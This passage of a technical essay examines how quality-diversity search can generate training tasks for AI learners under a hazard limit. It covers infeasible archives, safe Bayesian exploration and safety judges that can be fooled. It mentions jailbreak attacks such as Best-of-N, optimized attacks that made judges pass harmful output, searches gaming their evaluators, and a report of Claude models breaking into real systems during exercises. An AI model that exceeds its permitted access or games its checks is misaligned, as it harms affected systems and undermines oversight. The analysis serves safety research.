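| Small, mutation | 50 runs, 0.577 | 50 runs, 0.603 | 50 runs, 0.607 |
| Medium, mutation | 50 runs, 0.567 | 50 runs, 0.577 | 50 runs, 0.572 |
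| Large, mutation | 50 runs, 0.540 | 50 runs, 0.544 | 50 runs, 0.523 |

With recombination, discarding found a feasible large map in only 7 of 50 runs, roughly the rate expected from blind guessing. A run produces about 10,000 maps, so if one in 100,000 is feasible, the chance of finding any is about 10%. On medium maps, discarding usually found a feasible map, but its final maps were much less varied than those of FINS.

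With mutation alone, most of this disadvantage disappeared. Discarding succeeded in all 50 runs on large maps, and its diversity was almost the same as that of FINS, but it took about 20 generations on average to find its first feasible map, compared with about six for FINS. How much discarding hinders the search therefore depends a great deal on how the program alters its candidates, which a designer can change without changing the rule.

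Liapis and colleagues point out that mutation may score well on diversity only because it changes tiles directly and their measure compares maps tile by tile. The same effect could hide real differences between the methods.

Keeping infeasible maps was not enough by itself. With recombination, plain novelty search found a feasible large map in 34 of 50 runs, but it usually lost the map again and ended with an average of 0.1 feasible maps. FINS and FI2NS did better partly because they guaranteed that at least half of all offspring came from feasible parents. Without that guarantee, FI2NS ended its runs on large maps with about one feasible map.

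Population size also mattered. FINS produced significantly more varied maps than discarding did in 28 of the 42 comparisons, but in only 1 of the 12 that used 20 or 50 maps per generation. A task generator that can test only a few dozen tasks at a time may therefore gain little variety from breeding forbidden ones.

### Starting from permitted candidates

Discarding did worst in runs that had to find their first feasible map by luck. A task generator seldom has that problem, because someone can write a few harmless tasks to start from. Liapis and colleagues tested this situation by adding one hand-made feasible map to an otherwise random population. They also tested populations in which every starting map was feasible because it had no impassable tiles. These open maps are like the delivery robot's empty corridor, where nothing can go wrong.

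These are the diversity scores on large maps:

| Starting population and variation | Discarding | FINS | FI2NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feasible map, recombination | 0.274 | 0.360 | 0.431 |
| All feasible maps, recombination | 0.315 | 0.343 | 0.391 |
| One feasible map, mutation | 0.490 | 0.472 | 0.467 |
| All feasible maps, mutation | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.496 |

Breeding infeasible maps still gave more variety when the search used recombination, but with mutation, discarding them did as well or slightly better. Starting from safe tasks therefore removes the strongest reason to breed forbidden ones, which is that the search may otherwise never get started. Variety remains a reason to breed them, but only for some ways of altering candidates.

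The extra variety also came with more infeasible maps, which game designers have no reason to count. The program replaced nearly the whole population in each generation, so the final populations show roughly how many infeasible maps each method was making. On large maps with recombination and an all-feasible start, 97 of the final 100 maps were feasible under discarding and about 53 under FINS. FINS was therefore making about 47 infeasible maps per generation, compared with 3 under discarding, and its diversity was 9% higher. With mutation, FINS made about 66 infeasible maps per generation, compared with 28, with no gain in diversity.

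An infeasible game map wastes a little computing time, but if the rule were a hazard limit, FINS would have created about 15 times as many dangerous tasks in the first of these comparisons. FI2NS had the largest gain in the table, with 57% higher diversity than discarding when the search began with one feasible map. But it is also the method that would reward forbidden tasks for being dangerous in new ways.

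These results cover one kind of map and one kind of constraint. Nobody knows whether permitted tasks lie in separate clusters with forbidden ones between them, as D and A do in the delivery example, or whether a chain of harmless edits usually connects them. If such chains are common, a search can discard every forbidden task and lose little except time.

### When a forbidden task does harm

Producing a forbidden task can mean generating it, evaluating it, storing it or breeding new tasks from it. These steps carry different risks, and a designer can often allow one and prevent another.

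Generating a task is harmful if the description itself is dangerous, such as a working computer virus. Copies may remain in logs and backups after the search rejects it, so only limiting what the generator can produce helps.

Evaluation usually begins with a judge reading the description, which adds little risk. The danger comes from running the task. A robot that drives into traffic in a closed simulator damages nothing, but the first trial of task C on a real street could kill someone. If the learner performs the trial, it also matters what happens to the record of it.

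A search can keep unsafe results out of its archive and still learn from them. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-legged robot that taught itself varied ways of walking on real hardware, using five hours of data. The user defines a set of safe states, such as being upright. The program records every step in a dataset, but adds a skill to the archive only if the state was safe. The robot then trains on predictions from a model that has learned from the full dataset, including the falls.

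Training on falls makes sense, since a model with no data about falling will predict it poorly. The program also penalizes unsafe behavior during training, so it does not simply imitate what it recorded. But a task generator that worked the same way without the penalty could exclude every hazardous task from its archive and still train the learner on all of them.

Storing a forbidden task is harmful if the wrong person or program can access it. A mistake in one line of code could make the learner draw tasks from the infeasible archive instead of the feasible one.

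Breeding adds more forbidden tasks, which tend to become milder if the program selects for small violations and more instructive if it selects for quality.

### The danger of an infeasible archive

An infeasible archive of buildings holds bad floor plans, such as ones with doors in the wrong places, but under a hazard limit the archive holds hazardous tasks, which the program sorts by type and is designed to keep varied. This concern is an inference from how the methods work, since they were designed for making game levels and buildings.

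How much harm a stolen infeasible archive could do depends on the subject of its tasks. The delivery robot's archive would be a list of badly planned errands. If the generator wrote tasks in computer security or chemistry, the thief might have a ready-made set of exercises, at many levels of difficulty, for training another AI system to do harm.

Other fields also handle knowledge that is both useful and dangerous. Ecoffet and colleagues mention computer-security researchers, who try to disclose software flaws responsibly, and biodefense researchers, who have to balance secrecy against sharing information that keeps people safe. They suggest that designers of open-ended systems could learn from these practices, but warn that the lessons may not apply to a computer search.

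The program could keep a smaller or shorter-lived archive. It could leave out tasks far over the limit, such as those with hazard scores above 0.30. This would exclude C, at 0.40, and the search would lose D as well.

The program could instead delete each forbidden task after it has had a fixed number of offspring. If one in 50 of C's offspring is D, then 50 offspring give a 64% chance of producing D, and 150 give a 95% chance. Most of the benefit of keeping C therefore comes early, but an ordinary infeasible archive may keep it for the whole run.

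### Selective discovery

Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing how a search can find desirable candidates "without ever evaluating catastrophic ones". They call this problem selective discovery.

The benchmark would use an existing MAP-Elites system, known as an innovation engine, that evolves pictures. It has one cell for each kind of object that an image-recognition network can identify, and the network's confidence is the quality score. The tester gives the search a list of desirable cells and a list of undesirable ones. The search has to reach a high score in every desirable cell without ever finding a high-scoring candidate for an undesirable one. It is allowed to choose which elites to breed from. If the undesirable list contained weapons, the search might avoid breeding from pictures of tools, because a small change could make them look like weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues hope that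 relationships in meaning between cells could guide the search in this way.

The test is stricter than checking the finished archive, because a strong undesirable candidate counts as a failure even if the program deletes it immediately. Rejection could therefore fail the test, since it acts only after a candidate exists. A method that favored high quality among forbidden candidates would steer the search toward the candidates that count as failures.

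In another respect, the test is too lenient for a hazard limit. It permits weak candidates in undesirable cells, but a crude task can still be dangerous. The search also receives a complete list of what to avoid, so a good result would not show whether it can avoid dangers that nobody had listed.

Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest an easier version for novelty search, in which a robot must discover as many new behaviors as possible without ever hitting a wall.

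Nobody appears to have published a test of the main benchmark, so it is unknown how many desirable cells a search would have to give up to stay out of the undesirable ones. Three years after the proposal, an appendix to *OMNI* cited it and still described the safe use of open-ended search as an open question. The appendix suggested that feedback from people or other AI systems could update the model of interestingness so that the search would select fewer dangerous tasks. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) calls the safety problems of open-ended AI "underexplored".

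### Predicting hazard before a trial

A program that must never run a dangerous candidate has to predict each candidate's hazard beforehand. Optimization researchers call this problem safe exploration. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced a widely used method called SafeOpt. The paper's examples include therapies that might hurt a patient and robot settings that might damage the robot, where a single bad trial is unacceptable.

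SafeOpt fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the results of earlier trials. For any untried candidate $x$, the model gives a predicted value $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is small near candidates that the program has already tried and large far from them. The program then tries only candidates that would be safe even if the prediction were wrong by a chosen margin. For a hazard limit of 0.20 and a margin of two standard deviations, the rule is

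$$\mu(x) + 2\sigma(x) \le 0.20.$$

A task with a predicted hazard of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.03 has an upper bound of 0.18, so the program may try it. A task with a predicted hazard of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.04 has an upper bound of 0.23, so the program does not try it, even though the predicted hazard is below the limit. If the model is right, the chance that the true hazard exceeds the limit is 0.4% for the first task and about 11% for the second.

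The second task may become available later. If trials of similar tasks reduce its standard deviation to 0.02 and its prediction stays the same, its upper bound falls to 0.19. The set of tasks that the program classifies as safe thus grows outward from those it has already tried.

The full SafeOpt method also uses a limit $L$ on how fast the value can change from one candidate to another. In terms of hazard, a tried task $x$ shows that an untried task $x'$ is safe if

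$$u(x) + L\,d(x,x') \le 0.20,$$

where $u(x)$ is the upper bound for $x$ and $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two tasks. Sui and colleagues also describe a version that relies on the confidence bounds alone, like the rule above.

They prove that, with a probability the user chooses, every trial will be safe and the search will come close to the best candidate that it can safely reach. The proof needs several assumptions:

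- The user can supply at least one candidate that is known to be safe.
- Similar candidates have similar values, and the user knows bounds on how irregular the function is and how fast it changes.
- Measurement errors are limited in size and average out to zero.
- The candidates form a finite list.

The original method measures safety and quality with the same reward, so it searches for the highest reward while never accepting one below a threshold. A task generator would need separate models for hazard and quality, which later versions of the method allow.

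Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on artificial functions, film ratings and recordings of how the muscles of rats with spinal injuries responded to electrical stimulation. An ordinary optimizer soon chose unsafe options, while SafeOpt very rarely did. A simpler method that always tried the most promising candidate in the safe set was also safe, but it sometimes got stuck because it skipped unpromising candidates at the edge of the set, even when trying them would have shown that better ones beyond were safe. A QD search would probably get stuck less often, because it is designed to fill unpromising cells too.

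The best candidate that SafeOpt can reach safely may be much worse than the best safe candidate. If every route to a safe region passes through dangerous candidates, SafeOpt may never be able to show that the region is safe. It can skip over a dangerous candidate only if the safe one beyond it is close enough to known safe candidates for the model to predict with confidence that it is safe.

The assumption about similarity is the hardest to defend for tasks. Suppose distance is the number of edits, and C is one edit from A. Hazard rises from 0.10 to 0.40 in that single edit, so $L$ must be at least 0.30. Even at 0.30, A's hazard can't be used to show that any task one edit away is safe, because $0.10 + 0.30$ is well over 0.20, and the search never leaves its starting point. The paired tasks in *PlanGuard*, where one changed detail makes a harmless task risky, suggest that such jumps are easy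 to produce. A different measure of distance might place C far from A, but its designer would already have to know which details make a task dangerous.

Even in engineering, where smoothness is more plausible, the guarantee often does not hold in practice. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) reports that implementations usually replace the margin required by the proof with a constant, most often two standard deviations. The rule in the example above is such a shortcut, and no proof supports it. In the paper's experiments, such shortcuts led to significant errors in the bounds even on fairly easy problems.

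Using the correct margin requires an upper limit on the function's norm, a number that reflects how large and irregular the function is. Fiedler and colleagues say engineers currently have no way to work out such a limit from what they normally know. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer paper behind their article, a limit that is too low can easily lead to unsafe trials, and one that is far too high makes the bounds so wide that the search may stop exploring.

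Fiedler and colleagues propose a method that relies only on known upper limits for the rate of change and the measurement error. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. Both are improvements for someone tuning a machine, but they don't help much if a one-word edit can make a task's hazard jump.

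A task generator needs these predictions only when it has to run a task to measure the task's hazard, such as when a robot might lose its footing. If a judge can reliably score written descriptions, the generator can screen every candidate and run only the permitted ones.

### Robots that learn inside a safe zone

Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022), in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, combined prediction with QD search. Their method, RF-QD, is for robots that learn without a person carrying them back to the start after each trial. They tested it on a simulated six-legged robot that had to learn to walk in every direction without leaving a safe zone. The method works as follows:

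1. Try some random movements and train a group of neural networks to predict what the robot will do.
2. Run a QD search inside this learned model, breeding and testing new ways of walking without moving the robot.
3. From the resulting candidates, keep those whose predicted end position is safe, given where the robot is standing.
4. Choose one of these, for example the most novel, and perform it.
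5. Store the walk if it earns a place in the real archive, and use the new data to improve the model.
6. If the robot has left the safe zone, stop exploring and use a known walk to bring it back.

Much of the search takes place in the model, so the program can generate and breed from walks that would be dangerous at the moment, but it avoids evaluating them on the physical robot.

Each run had 10,000 trials in a circular safe zone with a two-meter radius. The table gives averages over ten runs. DA-QD is an earlier method that also searches in a learned model but does not check for safety.

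| Method | Steps outside the safe zone | Manual resets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QD search | 908 | 54 |
| DA-QD | 1,039.5 | 114 |
| RF-QD | 1.0 | 0 |

RF-QD also filled slightly more of its archive than DA-QD, so avoiding danger did not reduce variety here. In rooms with up to 15 columns as obstacles, it performed about as well as a version of DA-QD that received a manual reset after every collision. This comes close to the easier benchmark of Ecoffet and colleagues, but that benchmark allows no failures, and the robot occasionally stepped outside the zone.

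The conditions were favorable because the program had the locations of the hazards in advance, and the only danger was the robot being in the wrong place. The safety check covered only where a walk would end, so it could miss an obstacle on the way. The robot also made its first random movements before there was a model to screen them.

A more fundamental difference from a hazard limit is that the danger in RF-QD depends on where the robot is. A walk that is dangerous near the edge of the zone is harmless in the middle, so RF-QD can wait until the robot is in a better position. Waiting would not help with Task C, which is dangerous whenever the robot attempts it. The result therefore shows that a QD search can avoid dangerous trials when danger depends on the situation and the program can predict it. It does not show how much a search would lose if some candidates were never safe to try.

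Lim and colleagues did not run the learning process on a physical robot, and left that to later work. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from the move from simulation to the real world, because a behavior that is safe in a simulator may fail in reality. They suggest studying the problem with few resources by training in a crude simulator and then testing in a more accurate one that stands in for the real world. For example, POET's walkers could move to obstacle courses with slightly different physics.

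*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anyone who runs hazardous tasks because they are only simulated should therefore check that the simulator is cut off from the outside world.

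## Can hazard be measured as reliably as feasibility?

In most of the experiments described so far, a program could check exactly whether a candidate satisfied the rule. For example, to find out whether two bases on a game map are connected, a program starts at one base and marks every passable tile next to it, then every passable tile next to those, until there is nothing new to mark. If it has reached the other base, a path exists. This test is always right, no matter how many maps it checks.

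Nobody has a dependable test for harm in general. *EliteReplay* (2026) uses a verifier to test for correctness. It collects different solutions to the same training question, admits only those the verifier accepts, sorts them into cells by approach, and keeps the shorter solution when two fall in the same cell. The search aims for approaches that the language model rarely uses, which is not a problem as long as the verifier can detect wrong solutions, however unusual. A hazard judge would have to detect danger in equally unusual tasks, often with no correct answer to compare them with.

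Some hazards fall between these extremes. In *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) generated mazes for a trained agent. Whether a maze has a route to the goal depends only on its walls, so a program can check this exactly. How long the agent takes also depends on the agent, and the researchers measured it by averaging 50 attempts. In one maze with very few walls, the agent got stuck in the top half and never found the goal. Physical dangers can often be measured through repeated trials too. A program can count how often a simulated robot touches a person, and with enough trials and an accurate simulator, the count is nearly as reliable as an exact test.

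Every constrained QD method needs a measure that correctly separates acceptable tasks from unacceptable ones. Methods that select by violation, subtract a penalty or map violations also need the measure to show how far a task is from the limit, so that a task scoring 0.30 is closer to acceptable than one scoring 0.40. Connectivity provides this distance because the share of unconnected pairs falls as paths open up. The measure must also stay reliable as the archive grows, because an error rate measured on the first thousand tasks is of little use if it doesn't hold for later ones.

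### How a few errors can fill an archive

Suppose a search generates 100,000 candidate tasks, of which 2%, or 2,000, are hazardous. (All the numbers here are invented.) The judge misses 5% of the hazardous tasks, so 100 pass. If it never rejects a harmless task, 98,100 candidates pass in total, and about 0.1% of them are hazardous.

The archive, however, has only 1,000 cells, and its contents depend on which candidates win them. About 98 passing candidates compete for each cell.

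| Chance that a hazardous task that passed wins its cell | Hazardous tasks in the archive |
|---|---|
| The same as for any other candidate, about 1 in 98 | about 1 (0.1%) |
| 1 in 2 | about 50 (5%) |
| Certain, with each task in a different cell | 100 (10%) |

In the worst case, hazardous tasks are a hundred times as common in the archive as among the candidates that passed. A longer run makes this worse. After 200,000 candidates, 200 hazardous tasks have passed but the archive still has only 1,000 cells, so hazardous tasks could fill up to 20% of them.

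Selecting for quality favors hazardous tasks that the judge passes by mistake, if hazardous tasks tend to have higher quality. Task B, with a quality of 0.90, would replace task A in cell 1 if the judge passed it by mistake. Selecting for novelty also favors such tasks if the judge is worse at unfamiliar tasks, which is likely when its developers trained and tested it on familiar ones. Unfamiliar tasks also tend to land in empty cells, where they have no competition. Errors can multiply, because a hazardous task in the archive becomes a parent, and its offspring probably share whatever feature the judge missed.

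Selection does not always have this effect. If quality is unrelated to hazard, and the judge errs equally often on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, hazardous tasks fill only their proportional share of cells, about one here. They fill even fewer if danger makes a task less instructive, for example because most attempts end in an early crash.

### Searches that exploited their evaluators

One of the earliest uses of MAP-Elites shows how thoroughly such a search can exploit a learned evaluator. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures to match the classes learned by an image-recognition network. As in the innovation engine, each class had a cell and the network's confidence served as quality. They had hoped for recognizable pictures, but with a network trained on handwritten digits, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce images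 that looked nothing like digits, even though the network labeled them as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

A larger network, trained on 1.3 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, was harder to fool. Its median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 generations when the program used a generator that favors regular patterns, but only 22% after 20,000 generations when the program altered individual pixels.

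The pattern generator could produce recognizable pictures, since people had bred some by hand with the same kind of program. The search found unrecognizable images because it needed to produce only the features that distinguish one class from the rest. For example, an image that the network labeled a baseball had red stitching on a white background but was not recognizable as a ball.

Language models can be better evaluators, but they too become unreliable at the extremes. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) used MAP-Elites to write short stories and opinion pieces, with a language model scoring both quality and descriptor. Human ratings of some of the results generally rose with the model's scores, but were unrelated to them among the highest-scoring texts. When a cruder evaluator scored texts by how closely they matched a one-line description of the desired topic, the search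 found high-scoring texts that nearly repeated the description.

*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports a similar case from research on computer systems. A language model had to write a program that spread work evenly among "experts", the parts of a large AI model that share its computation. The model's program got a good balance score by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Such exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. This supports restricting what a task generator may change.

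In all these cases, the search selected for higher scores from the evaluator. Rejecting tasks above a hazard limit puts less pressure on the hazard judge, because a task gains nothing from scoring further below the limit. Methods that breed forbidden tasks toward the limit, or subtract a penalty for hazard, do reward lower scores. These methods, like a solver that has to bring the score within the limit, would accept an edit that misleads the judge without making the task less hazardous.

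### A predictor that learns from its mistakes

Bhatt and colleagues built a way of correcting the evaluator into the search itself. Their method, DSAGE, generates mazes and *Super Mario* levels that bring out varied behavior in a game-playing agent. Simulating the agent took 3.5 seconds on average for a maze and 53 seconds for a *Mario* level, so they trained a neural network, called a surrogate, to predict the results. After some random levels have provided the first training data, the method repeats these steps:

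1. Train the surrogate on the simulation results collected so far, up to the latest 20,000.
2. Run a QD search that uses the surrogate's predictions instead of simulations, and store the results in a temporary surrogate archive.
3. Divide that archive into blocks of neighboring cells and pick one candidate at random from each block.
4. Simulate the agent on these candidates, and let them compete for places in a separate ground-truth archive according to their true results.

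The search in step 2 makes about 1.5 million predictions in 90 seconds. In the maze experiments, DSAGE needed about 34,000 simulations to match the score that MAP-Elites reached with 100,000. (The score adds up the quality of all the elites.)

The predictions were often wrong. After a complete run, Bhatt and colleagues filled one more surrogate archive and simulated everything in it. Only 0.06% of the mazes and 2% of the *Mario* levels landed in the predicted cell. Exact matches are hard to achieve in the maze archive because it had 41,472 cells, but the mazes were off by 54 cells on average.

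Some features were much easier to predict than others. On a separate set of mazes, the surrogate's estimate of the number of wall cells was off by 0.4 on average, out of a possible 256. Its estimate of the agent's path length was off by 97, out of a possible 648. Wall cells are visible in the layout, but path length depends on the agent's behavior. Hazard often depends on the learner's behavior too, so it may be similarly hard to predict.

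Some of these errors may have occurred because the network predicted poorly everywhere, not because the search exploited it. But Bhatt and colleagues call the wrongly predicted candidates "adversarial examples", and correcting them made a large difference. In the maze experiments, simulating only one candidate per block allowed about 220 rounds of correction within the budget, compared with six or seven when they simulated the whole surrogate archive. The full method scored 16,447, while the version with few rounds scored 14,568, or 14,936 when given as much training in total.

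Each round starts with an empty surrogate archive. Nikolaidis, a co-author, later called this an important part of the method, because each version of the network fills different cells.

A hazard judge could improve in the same way if something else filled the simulator's role. A simulator could still check tasks for collisions, but people would have to check for many other harms, and they could not check tens of thousands of tasks. A task generator could still copy the two-archive design. The first archive would hold tasks the judge had approved, and the second would hold tasks that had also passed a more reliable check. The learner would train only on the second.

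### Safety judges on unfamiliar text

Language models are now often used to detect harmful text, and recent tests of them as judges are discouraging. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 responses that four language models gave to harmful requests, many of them under attacks designed to overcome the models' refusals. People rated each response for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then tested four published safety judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The judges' accuracy averaged less than 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

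The judges' scores also had no consistent relation to the human ratings. A two-population method that used such scores to select forbidden tasks would select them almost at random.

The paper also shows how a search can collect a judge's errors. An attack called Best-of-N tries a request up to 10,000 times and counts as successful if the judge flags any response as harmful. With that many attempts, it is likely to produce a harmless response that the judge flags by mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N seemed the most successful attack, but it became the least successful after the researchers corrected for such mistakes.

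A task generator would collect the opposite errors, hazardous tasks that are judged safe. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) studied judges under deliberate attack and found that their robustness depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, some optimized attacks in that study made judges pass every harmful output as safe. A QD search isn't designed to fool its judge, so this result is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

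The accuracy figures probably understate how accurate the judges are on ordinary tasks. People rated only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the sample left out easy cases such as plain refusals. The four judges were also open models from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest current models would probably do better. But a long search for novelty will eventually produce difficult cases, and a high score on familiar examples does not show how a judge will handle them.

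### Safety certificates that expire

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that a finding of safety can go out of date as an open-ended system produces more novel things. Let $h(A)$ be the harm done by a product $A$, which here would be a task, and let $M_t$ be what an observer has learned by time $t$. The observer's estimate of the risk from a later product is

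$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t],$$

and the product is acceptably safe at time $t$ if this is no higher than a limit $\epsilon$. Certification fails if

$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon < R_t(A_{t^*})\quad\text{for some } t<t'<t^*.$$

In other words, the products that come soon after an inspection may be acceptable while later ones are not.

Taken literally, the condition describes a fairly manageable case, because the observer's estimate of the later task's harm is over the limit and a filter using that estimate would reject the task. It would be worse if the estimate stayed under the limit while the true harm exceeded it. This becomes more likely as tasks move away from anything the observer has seen, but it is not inevitable. Sheth and colleagues say that a parallel condition, about alignment with human values, does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

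The judge's error rate, if measured on early tasks, may no longer hold later in the search, although a stored task doesn't become dangerous just because the search has moved on. Suppose the judge in the leakage example misses 5% of hazardous tasks in the first half of the run and 30% in the second. If 1,000 hazardous tasks appear in each half, the judge passes 50 in the first and 300 in the second. The total is 350, compared with the 100 predicted from the original error rate.

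Sheth and colleagues propose several ways to slow or limit the drift. One is to keep exploration within a fixed distance of behaviors already known to be safe, using a measure of novelty that also accounts for safety limits. Gaussian-process confidence bounds could enforce this in some settings, and language-model judges could estimate novelty and risk for tasks written in natural language. They also propose a novelty budget, which caps how much each product may differ from the previous one.

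Even with a cap on the size of each step, 50 small steps can take the search a long way from its starting point. A one-word edit can also make a task dangerous while staying well under the cap. A cap would still give people time to inspect new kinds of task before the search built many others on them.

Sheth and colleagues also suggest having lightweight monitors screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable reviewers. This saves effort, but a hazardous task that the lightweight monitor misses never reaches the reviewers. They also propose judges that keep learning alongside the system, and safety tests that become harder as it develops. They present all of these as research directions and do not test them.

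The paper also answers three objections:

- Open-ended systems may develop cooperative behavior without outside control. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in controlled settings is not evidence of reliable safety elsewhere.
- Open-ended search can make AI more robust by finding its weaknesses. They agree, but say that the same mechanisms can produce failures that are harder to predict.
- Safety rules may be unenforceable, or so strict that they destroy the benefits. They reply that they want early safety analysis, not broad restrictions on development.

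The last reply is a reason to study the problem, but it doesn't settle whether any constraint can keep working in a system that keeps producing unfamiliar tasks.

### Lower limits and more judges

The simplest precaution is to set the limit below the acceptable level of hazard. Suppose the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. A task with a true hazard of 0.25 then has a 16% chance of passing a limit of 0.20, but only about a 0.1% chance of passing a limit of 0.10. The lower limit would also exclude harmless tasks, including D, the crossing with a signal, which scores 0.15.

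A margin works only if the judge's scores are roughly right. If the judge overlooks a danger and scores the task 0.02, no practical limit will exclude it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how often one judge, JailJudge, scored the harmful response higher in random pairs of one harmful and one harmless response. For responses from one of the models, the figure ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. At 50%, lowering the limit is no better than rejecting tasks at random.

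Several judges are much better than one if their errors are independent. If three judges each miss 5% of hazardous tasks and a task must pass all three, only one hazardous task in 8,000 gets through. The leakage example had 2,000 hazardous tasks, so probably none would reach the archive. But if 2% of hazardous tasks contain a danger that all three judges overlook, at least 40 of the 2,000 will pass.

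Real judges seem to share weaknesses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of responses overall, but on only 17% to 30% of those that all the other judges got wrong. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues scored images by the average confidence of three different image-recognition networks, evolution still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of 1,000 classes. Requiring every network to accept an image would have been a stricter test than averaging. Judges that work in different ways, such as a language model and a collision counter, may share fewer weaknesses.

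### Scoring the archive again

A judge may score the same task differently each time, and MAP-Elites tends to keep candidates that got lucky scores. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, studied this problem on four simulated robot tasks with random variation. MAP-Elites overestimated the value of its archive more than any other method they compared. Even a version that generated only random candidates had more accurate scores on three of the four tasks, because MAP-Elites keeps testing close relatives of its elites until one gets a lucky score. *Extract-QD Framework* adds that the overestimation can escalate, since only a still luckier candidate can then replace the lucky one in its cell.

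Flageat and Cully therefore tried re-scoring the whole archive in every generation and averaging each candidate's scores. This gave better archives than MAP-Elites on all four tasks. They got worse results when they tested each new candidate several times before admitting it, apparently because this excluded fragile candidates that could have led to better ones. To enforce a hazard limit, however, a system that re-scores its archive would have to withhold new tasks from the learner until the later checks were done.

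Re-scoring an entire archive of 1,000 tasks would add 1,000 judgments to each generation, even if each generation produced only 100 new tasks. *Extract-QD Framework* uses a quarter of its evaluations to re-score stored candidates, so a generation with 128 evaluations tests 96 new candidates and re-scores 32 old ones. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026), which describes a QD system for text and code, re-scores 10% of its elites in each generation and compares candidates by their median quality over three evaluations.

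How to combine repeated hazard scores depends on whether it is worse to miss hazardous tasks or to reject harmless ones. Suppose the judge misses hazardous tasks at random 5% of the time and wrongly rejects 1% of harmless ones. If a single bad score removes a task, re-scoring the archive once cuts the worst case from 100 hazardous tasks to about 5, and a second re-scoring probably removes them all. But after 50 rounds, about 40% of harmless tasks would have been removed too. Using the median of three scores at entry would let through about 15 of the 2,000 hazardous tasks and reject only 0.03% of harmless ones.

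Re-scoring has these benefits only if the judge's errors are random. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, all 100 tasks stay in the archive no matter how often it scores them. Re-scoring helps with consistent mistakes only after the judge has changed, and then one pass through the whole archive is worth doing.

### Audits and retraining

Consistent mistakes require an independent check, usually by people. In the worst case of the leakage example, 10% of the archive is hazardous, and a random audit of 30 stored tasks has about a 96% chance of finding at least one hazardous task. Only 0.1% of all the candidates that passed the judge are hazardous, so reviewers would need to check about 2,900 of them for a 95% chance of finding one. Auditing the archive is therefore far more efficient than auditing the candidates that passed the judge. But if only one stored task in 1,000 is hazardous,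 an audit of 30 has just a 3% chance of finding it.

Auditing every task that opens a new cell would focus the checks on unfamiliar tasks. An archive of 1,000 cells would need at most 1,000 such checks, however long the search ran. If the judge had passed all four delivery tasks, this audit would catch C, which opens cell 2, but miss B, which replaces A in a filled cell. The program could also audit replacements that sharply raise a cell's quality, as B does. Picking one stored task from each block of neighboring cells, as DSAGE does, would spread further checks across the archive.

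Developers can then retrain the judge on the mistakes that the audits find. Nguyen and colleagues similarly added a class for "fooling images" to their networks' training data. This did not help with handwritten digits. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training data, but evolution still found new ones that fooled the network with 99.99% confidence. With photographs, however, a single round reduced the median confidence of evolved images from 88% to 12%.

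They suspect that the photograph network improved more because evolved patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits. The retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 recognizable pictures to the class for fooling images. People had bred these pictures with the same kind of generator, so the network had learned to detect the generator's style. A hazard judge retrained on one generator's tasks could learn the same shortcut and reject harmless tasks because of how they are written.

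## Does an archive free of hazardous tasks produce a safe learner?

The learner may become dangerous even if the judge never makes a mistake and every task in the archive is harmless, because a hazard limit on tasks doesn't govern how the learner solves them or what it can do afterwards. A designer who wants a safe learner may need separate rules for the tasks, for the learner's behavior during training, and for the skills it acquires. Constrained QD search supplies only the rule for tasks. Most methods for the other two come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

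### How harmless tasks can go wrong

Task A, in which the delivery robot carries a parcel across a busy station hall, is well under the hazard limit. But if the reward depends only on how quickly the parcel arrives, the robot may learn to push through the crowd. It would then behave much as if it had trained on task B, even though the archive never contained B.

Harmless skills can also combine into a harmful one. In another invented example, a delivery robot learns in one task to open apartment doors with a code so that it can deliver inside, and in another to collect a parcel that a customer wants to return. It could then also enter an apartment and take a parcel that nobody asked it to collect.

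A judge that scores tasks one at a time cannot detect hazards that arise when the learner combines skills from several tasks. Scoring combinations of tasks would help, but an archive of 1,000 tasks contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. It would also require predicting which skills the learner will take from each task. Preventing the learner from combining skills is not an option, because that ability is the usual reason for training on varied tasks.

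### Agents that tampered with their rewards

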